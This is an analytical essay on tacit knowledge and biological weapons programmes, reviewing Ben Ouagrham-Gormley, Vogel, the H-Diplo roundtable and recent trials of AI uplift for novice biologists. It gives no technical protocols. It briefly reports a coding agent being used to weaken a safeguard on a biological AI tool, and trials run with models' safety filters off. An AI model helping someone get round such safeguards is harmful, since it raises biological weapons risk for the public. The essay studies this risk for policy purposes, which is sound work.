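Secrecy damages learning because it limits the personal contact through which tacit knowledge spreads. The Soviet authorities avoided creating direct links between institutes so that no one would know too much. As a result, people working on successive stages of a weapon had trouble coordinating. Nolan (2015), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, describes scientists who could barely talk to colleagues in their own laboratories. KGB officers reported on their progress, and some scientists falsified results or followed orders they knew would fail.

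Nolan also reports that Soviet results improved the few times the authorities let scientists talk more freely. The American programme had similar problems in its early years, when its secrecy rules were too strict. These changes within a single programme are more persuasive evidence than the contrast between rich and poor programmes, because the country and many of the staff stayed the same. But Soviet officials relaxed the rules when they wanted to speed up a particular job, and the extra attention may also have helped.

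The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) explains that each member has had to use its own resources to judge whether the others comply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the treaty can hinder a programme even without inspections, because a government that breaks it has to hide the work. Secrecy, she argues, makes the work more expensive and pushes managers towards the kind of organisation in which people learn least. She accepts the usual objection that hidden programmes are harder to detect, but says they are also less likely to succeed.

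The historical support for this is mixed. According to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*, President Nixon abolished the American programme in November 1969, before the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but then greatly expanded its programme. The expanded programme failed to produce weapons based on engineered organisms, as her argument would predict. But this goal was harder than the earlier ones, so secrecy may explain only part of the failure.

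Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add inspections, though she concedes that the system proposed in 2001 would not have caught a violator in the act. She thinks the interruptions themselves can set a weapons programme back. Scientists constantly adjust their methods without writing the changes down, and a team that has to stop and hide its work may be unable to pick up where it left off. The Convention still had no such system when its 2022 review conference set up a working group that could discuss verification. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress was unlikely in the international climate of the time.

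### Objections and replies in the 2016 roundtable

In 2016, H-Diplo, an online network for scholars of international history, published four reviews of the book with a reply from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. All four reviewers admired it, but two political scientists, Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, raised objections that bear on how much it proves.

Hymans objected that the book never clearly says what counts as success. Researchers usually date a country's nuclear success from its first test, but biological weapons have no equivalent milestone. In her reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote that defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and conceded that the definition belonged in the main text. By this definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and the other three did not.

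The definition answers the narrow complaint but makes the book's conclusion less reassuring. If the test is causing mass casualties, both large programmes passed it, and the disappointment she describes is mostly about military requirements and the return on money spent. Hymans thought military requirements might be the wrong standard. An army wants a weapon it can aim, with predictable effects that spare its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of this. He concluded that a weapon for that purpose may be easier to make, and the reply does not really address this.

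Hymans's main example was a lethal leak of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. He wrote that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident, that the anthrax was still under development, and that Soviet scientists finished the production process only in the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. In her view, an agent is not a weapon until people have also developed and tested a way to deliver it.

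This reply defends her definition, but Hymans's point still holds because an unfinished product can kill many people. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a state programme with decades of experience, so the case does not show that a small group could do the same. Her definition also excludes the 1984 salmonella attack by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, a religious leader in Oregon. She regards it as localised contamination with a crude agent. The exclusion is consistent, but it means that the book's pessimism about terrorist weapons does not apply to small attacks.

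Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from Moscow, while Iraq's smaller staff had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. She replied that Soviet scientists had little autonomy, because the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility, and that South Africa's scientists did badly despite being free of political control. She credited the Soviet successes to particular directors and politicians who had overcome the system.

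Her reply shows that autonomy alone does not explain the results. The appeal to able individuals is less satisfying, because the framework gives no way to tell in advance which badly organised programme will have them. South Africa is also a doubtful case. Hymans noted that the programme's main assignment was to make assassination weapons, which death squads then used extensively, so by its sponsors' standard it succeeded. Montgomery had wanted a table scoring all five programmes on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this might oversimplify how the factors interact. Without something like it, however, almost any outcome can be made to fit the framework afterwards.

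Montgomery's most important objection concerned genetic engineering. The book uses the Soviet failure to produce engineered weapons as evidence that new technology does not remove the need for skill. Montgomery answered that a programme with so many problems is a poor test of what the technology can do, and wondered how it had produced anything useful. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply strengthens his case, because she blames the failure on political interference, secrecy, poor coordination and a weak economy. If she is right, a well-run programme might have succeeded with the same technology.

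Egert raised a different difficulty, which is that terrorists can choose cheaper and quicker ways to kill people and may never try a weapon that takes years and might not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that this was possible and that Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and stable base, had been more like a state than most terrorist groups are. The rarity of biological attacks is therefore only weak evidence that terrorists lack the skill, since many groups may have preferred bombs.

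She also corrected Hymans's reading of the book as claiming that biological weapons are at least as hard to produce as nuclear ones. She wrote that it says only that the difficulties are different.

### Dissuasion and the American paper of 2015

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to stop telling potential enemies that biological weapons are easy to make. In a later article, whose abstract appears in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, she calls current biodefence efforts "more persuasive than dissuasive". She would rather officials emphasised how often programmes have failed, and she regards the WMD Commission's 2008 forecast as an example of what to avoid.

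Her best evidence is a statement by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were simple to produce from easily available materials. This is direct testimony that claims of ease attracted al-Qaeda's interest, though it does not show that the interest brought the group any closer to a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk of how easy the weapons were was a trick to make terrorists waste their time. His suspicion is also a problem for dissuasion, because a group that distrusts Washington's claims that the weapons are easy to make may not believe its warnings that they are difficult.

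Montgomery asked why anyone should discourage enemies from wasting their efforts on weapons that will not work. He noted that in the late 1970s American officials let Iran buy lasers for enriching uranium because they thought the method unworkable. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that ignoring biological weapons programmes would undermine the ban on them, that American intelligence has a poor record of judging such programmes, and that people may achieve in one setting what they could not in another. These are good reasons not to leave a programme alone, but they also limit what governments can honestly say to discourage one, since she accepts that the weapons are feasible in the right conditions.

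Her view of tacit knowledge also led her to criticise American aid to former Soviet weapons scientists. To keep them from selling their skills abroad, the United States paid many of them to stay at their old institutes, often studying the same organisms. She once thought this sensible, but later concluded that where the knowledge was communal, the payments kept weapons teams in practice, and that the programme should have encouraged people to move into other fields.

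In August 2015 the United States submitted a paper on tacit knowledge to a meeting of the Convention's members, citing her research and Vogel's. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015) reproduces several passages from the paper. American officials wrote that written knowledge alone "may be insufficient" to develop biological weapons, and that a shortage of people with tacit knowledge greatly hinders anyone who has only materials, equipment and methods. They asked members to agree on what "tacit knowledge" means before discussing the risks of new technology.

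The paper brought her argument into official discussions, but it predicted that automation would eventually make some tacit knowledge obsolete, while new technologies would require people to learn new skills in the meantime. This view is closer to Revill and Jefferson's middle position than to her confidence that the barrier will last.

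## Vogel on threat assessment, and whether new technology replaces skill

Kathleen Vogel, a chemist who moved into the social study of science, studied the American analysts who had to judge from a distance what makers of biological weapons could do, whereas Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the makers themselves. Vogel's main works on this are *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* and the article *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, both from 2013. She argues that analysts paid most attention to published papers, genetic databases, equipment, supplies and money, and much less to how long people need to learn the work, how often it fails, and whether a machine that runs well in a university would run in a hideout.

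Vogel contrasts two views of biotechnology presented at a 2012 London workshop she helped organise. Gerald Epstein, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, described a "biotech revolution" model, in which the technology keeps getting more powerful and easier to obtain, and hostile groups readily adopt it. Paul Martin, a sociologist, described a slower "biotech evolution". Long-running case studies had found that new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful. Vogel prefers Martin's model, but the 35-year figure comes from commercial products, which have to be safe, reliable and profitable. A weapon does not need to meet those standards, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a weapon would take to develop.

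She also thinks the intelligence agencies' hiring reinforced the habit. The CIA created centres for technical weapons specialists, and in 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a panel of outside biologists. Vogel found no sign that the panel included historians or social scientists, although it recruited through a scheme originally meant to bring in such people.

### The Iraqi mobile laboratories

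In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, wrongly told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. *'Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death'* (Vogel, 2008) recounts how all his evidence for them was discredited within a year.

Most of the intelligence about Iraq's alleged mobile production of biological weapons came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and gave the Americans almost no access to him. The Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated nearly 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but did not check whether he was reliable because its officers considered that the analysts' job. The analysts checked whether his story was technically plausible, and it was. He gave a lot of detail, and moving production onto vehicles would have been a sensible way to avoid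 inspectors. By October 2002, US intelligence agencies had gone from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging with "high confidence" that it did.

American contractors replicated the design and found that "it works", according to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. This did not show whether Iraq had built one. After the invasion, CIA analysts identified two captured trailers as probable weapons plants, but investigators concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. In May 2004, the CIA formally declared that Curveball's reports were fabricated.

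Vogel blames the separation of technical analysts from everyone else. At a talk summarised by Patel (2013) in *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*, she said that the technical analysts found Curveball's information so compelling that they did not look for confirmation, and that non-technical colleagues could have told them he was a taxi driver. Her explanation has some support, since CIA officers who handled human sources had raised concerns about him as early as 2000, and serious doubts never reached Powell.

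But an analyst who asked Vogel's questions about Iraq's skills and organisation might well have believed the lie, because Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before 1991 and still had trained scientists afterwards. The agencies had also badly underestimated the earlier programme, which made them readier to believe the worst about a new one. When an audience member at the talk raised the influence of politics, Vogel agreed that it mattered too. The case is good evidence that specialists can be too impressed by technical detail, but the most direct cause of the error was that nobody properly checked the witness.

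### What two genomics papers left out

Vogel's other main examples are scientific papers that seemed to show anyone could make dangerous organisms. In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook, New York, announced they had made poliovirus using commercially available materials. The paper alarmed members of Congress. Vogel found that the experiment had worked only after the team learned to recognise, by sight and other senses, when one preparation was ready. People without this skill failed to repeat the experiment even with the materials and written instructions, and poliovirus specialists found the skill hard to acquire.

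This is stronger evidence than the fourteen years of work behind the H5N1 paper, because here other people tried to follow the instructions and failed. But Vogel's article does not report how many people tried or for how long.

Vogel's second example is the J. Craig Venter Institute's synthesis of a small bacterium's genome, published in 2008. The work took ten researchers several years, with help from three specialist companies. Vogel concludes that synthesizing larger genomes required more skill and teamwork. But the project was the first of its kind, and first attempts are usually slow. The companies' involvement also shows that a team can sometimes buy a skill as a service instead of learning it, much as laboratories now buy PCR machines.

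### Vogel's remedy

Vogel wants intelligence agencies to use red teams, groups of outsiders whose job is to challenge the prevailing analysis. These teams would study particular people in particular places, including their training, their managers and how they adapt techniques to local conditions. She also proposes permanent teams of technical and social specialists who would be jointly responsible for an assessment, so that neither group could work alone.

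A reviewer for H-Diplo | ISSF points out that academic studies of weapons programmes are mostly retrospective, and that detailed information is scarce, particularly about terrorist groups. Analysts have to judge a programme while it is still hidden. They may learn that a group has bought equipment long before they learn who will use it, so they may focus on materials partly because that is what they can find out about. Vogel's article gives no evidence that mixed teams would make better forecasts, but her proposal would at least make analysts state their assumptions about a group's skills.

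### The argument that tacit knowledge is overrated

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute. They argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume, because motivated individuals have mastered demanding technical work without an apprenticeship. If so, much of what such people need can be put into words, and an AI model can supply it, answer questions and help when something goes wrong.

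Their examples show that people can learn some skills without being taught by another person, as MacKenzie and Spinardi had already conceded about nuclear weapons. But people who teach themselves successfully are easier to notice than those who give up, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often people succeed. One person's mastery of a technique also does not show that a group could combine many techniques.

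AI should be most useful for what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but usually don't. A newcomer can ask a model hundreds of basic questions without exhausting anyone's patience or making a colleague suspicious. There is some evidence that models have learned practical advice of this sort. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that a leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of virology troubleshooting. It is less clear how a model could give someone manual skill, or give a team experience of working together.

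### Trials of AI assistance

Researchers have begun to measure uplift, which is how much using AI improves a person's performance compared with having only other resources, such as the internet. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of difficult computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted without AI, although the comparison was unequal because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

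The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices' scores partly measure how well they passed on the models' answers. The study shows that AI greatly improves access to explicit knowledge, and probably to some relational tacit knowledge. It cannot show whether the novices could have used the answers in a laboratory.

In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that did test practical work. The researchers saw signs that AI helped, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, only a very large difference would have been convincing. The pilot mainly shows that such a trial is possible.

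Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks chosen to model advanced biological work. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and assessors did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers.

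Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. The researchers then pooled the results in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling. An effect as large as the fourfold gain on computer-based questions looks unlikely for these novices and models.

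Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI tended to get further even when they did not finish, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues describe their results as a gap between what models can do in written tests and what they add in a laboratory, which critics of the materials-first view would expect. But the trial also contains evidence for Brent and McKelvey. Nine novices, about one in seventeen, completed the core sequence in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of them did it without AI. One task also proved much easier than expected for both groups, although people usually learn the skills for it from a mentor.

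These novices had advantages that a secret group would lack. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. Because each novice worked alone, the trial could not measure the communal knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers so important.

### Few finishers, old models and inexperienced people

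The low completion rate limits what the trial can show. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, and somewhat better evidence against a very large effect.

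Most of the trial used AI systems released by mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and more experienced users may get better help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody can simply extrapolate from the result either, because better answers might make practice more productive but would not remove the need for it.

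Perhaps the biggest problem is the choice of novices as participants. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions, is more likely to notice a wrong answer, and has less to learn before becoming dangerous. Most state programmes started with trained scientists, and even Vector's virologists needed years to learn weapons work. Testing whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker does not show whether AI could shorten those years.

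Tests of experienced people have so far mostly involved written work. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students did slightly better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experts gained more in accuracy than the students. Anthropic reported a larger effect in 2026 in the system card, or safety report, for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, although the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The two companies used different tests, so comparing the results does not reliably measure progress, and each was assessing its own product. Still, the later result suggests that AI can help experts as well as novices.

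No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. This gap matters more for threat assessment than the small number of novices who finished.

### The dispute over deskilling

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical that AI will replace skill. In her interview with Hear This Idea, she argued that new tools solve some problems but create others, and that people need expertise to recognise and fix the new ones. She gave the example of researchers who used AI to list tens of thousands of possible toxic chemicals. The researchers had not made any of them, and drug companies know that ideas that look promising on a computer often fail later. She did not rule out that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon, but wanted analysts to ask who the user was and how much the tool would help that person.

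She develops the argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. She writes that AI instructions are still explicit knowledge, and that a beginner cannot tell which of them are wrong. Even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions, as Soviet scientists found when they moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but says they would still have to test its suggestions by experiment.

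The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports her, because its participants often received wrong answers and had trouble getting accurate ones. But her argument is weaker if the AI can find its own mistakes, as it already does in computer work. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents are reducing the expertise needed to use, modify and build specialised biological AI tools. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software over many steps with little supervision. In the one case they tested, an AI engineer with no biology background used an agent to weaken a safeguard on such a tool, though Righetti and colleagues thought the actual risk was most likely low.

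Luca Righetti was also a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because an agent can do much of the programming itself, whereas a chatbot can only advise someone working at a laboratory bench. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that a tool is useless without a skilled user is becoming less true of software, but the GovAI analysis does not show that it has stopped being true of laboratory work. Righetti and colleagues suggest that automation may eventually take over some of that work too. They also think a lack of good biological data may limit what coding agents can achieve. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million to train, but its training data cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect.

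The two sides also disagree about what governments should do. Righetti and colleagues want developers to restrict access to the most powerful biological tools, and governments to control dangerous data and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes regulating a new technology before studying it. She would rather strengthen export controls, for much the same reason she favours inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She also wants researchers to watch scientists use AI in real experiments and record where it helps or fails. This would provide some of the evidence on experienced users that trials of novices cannot.
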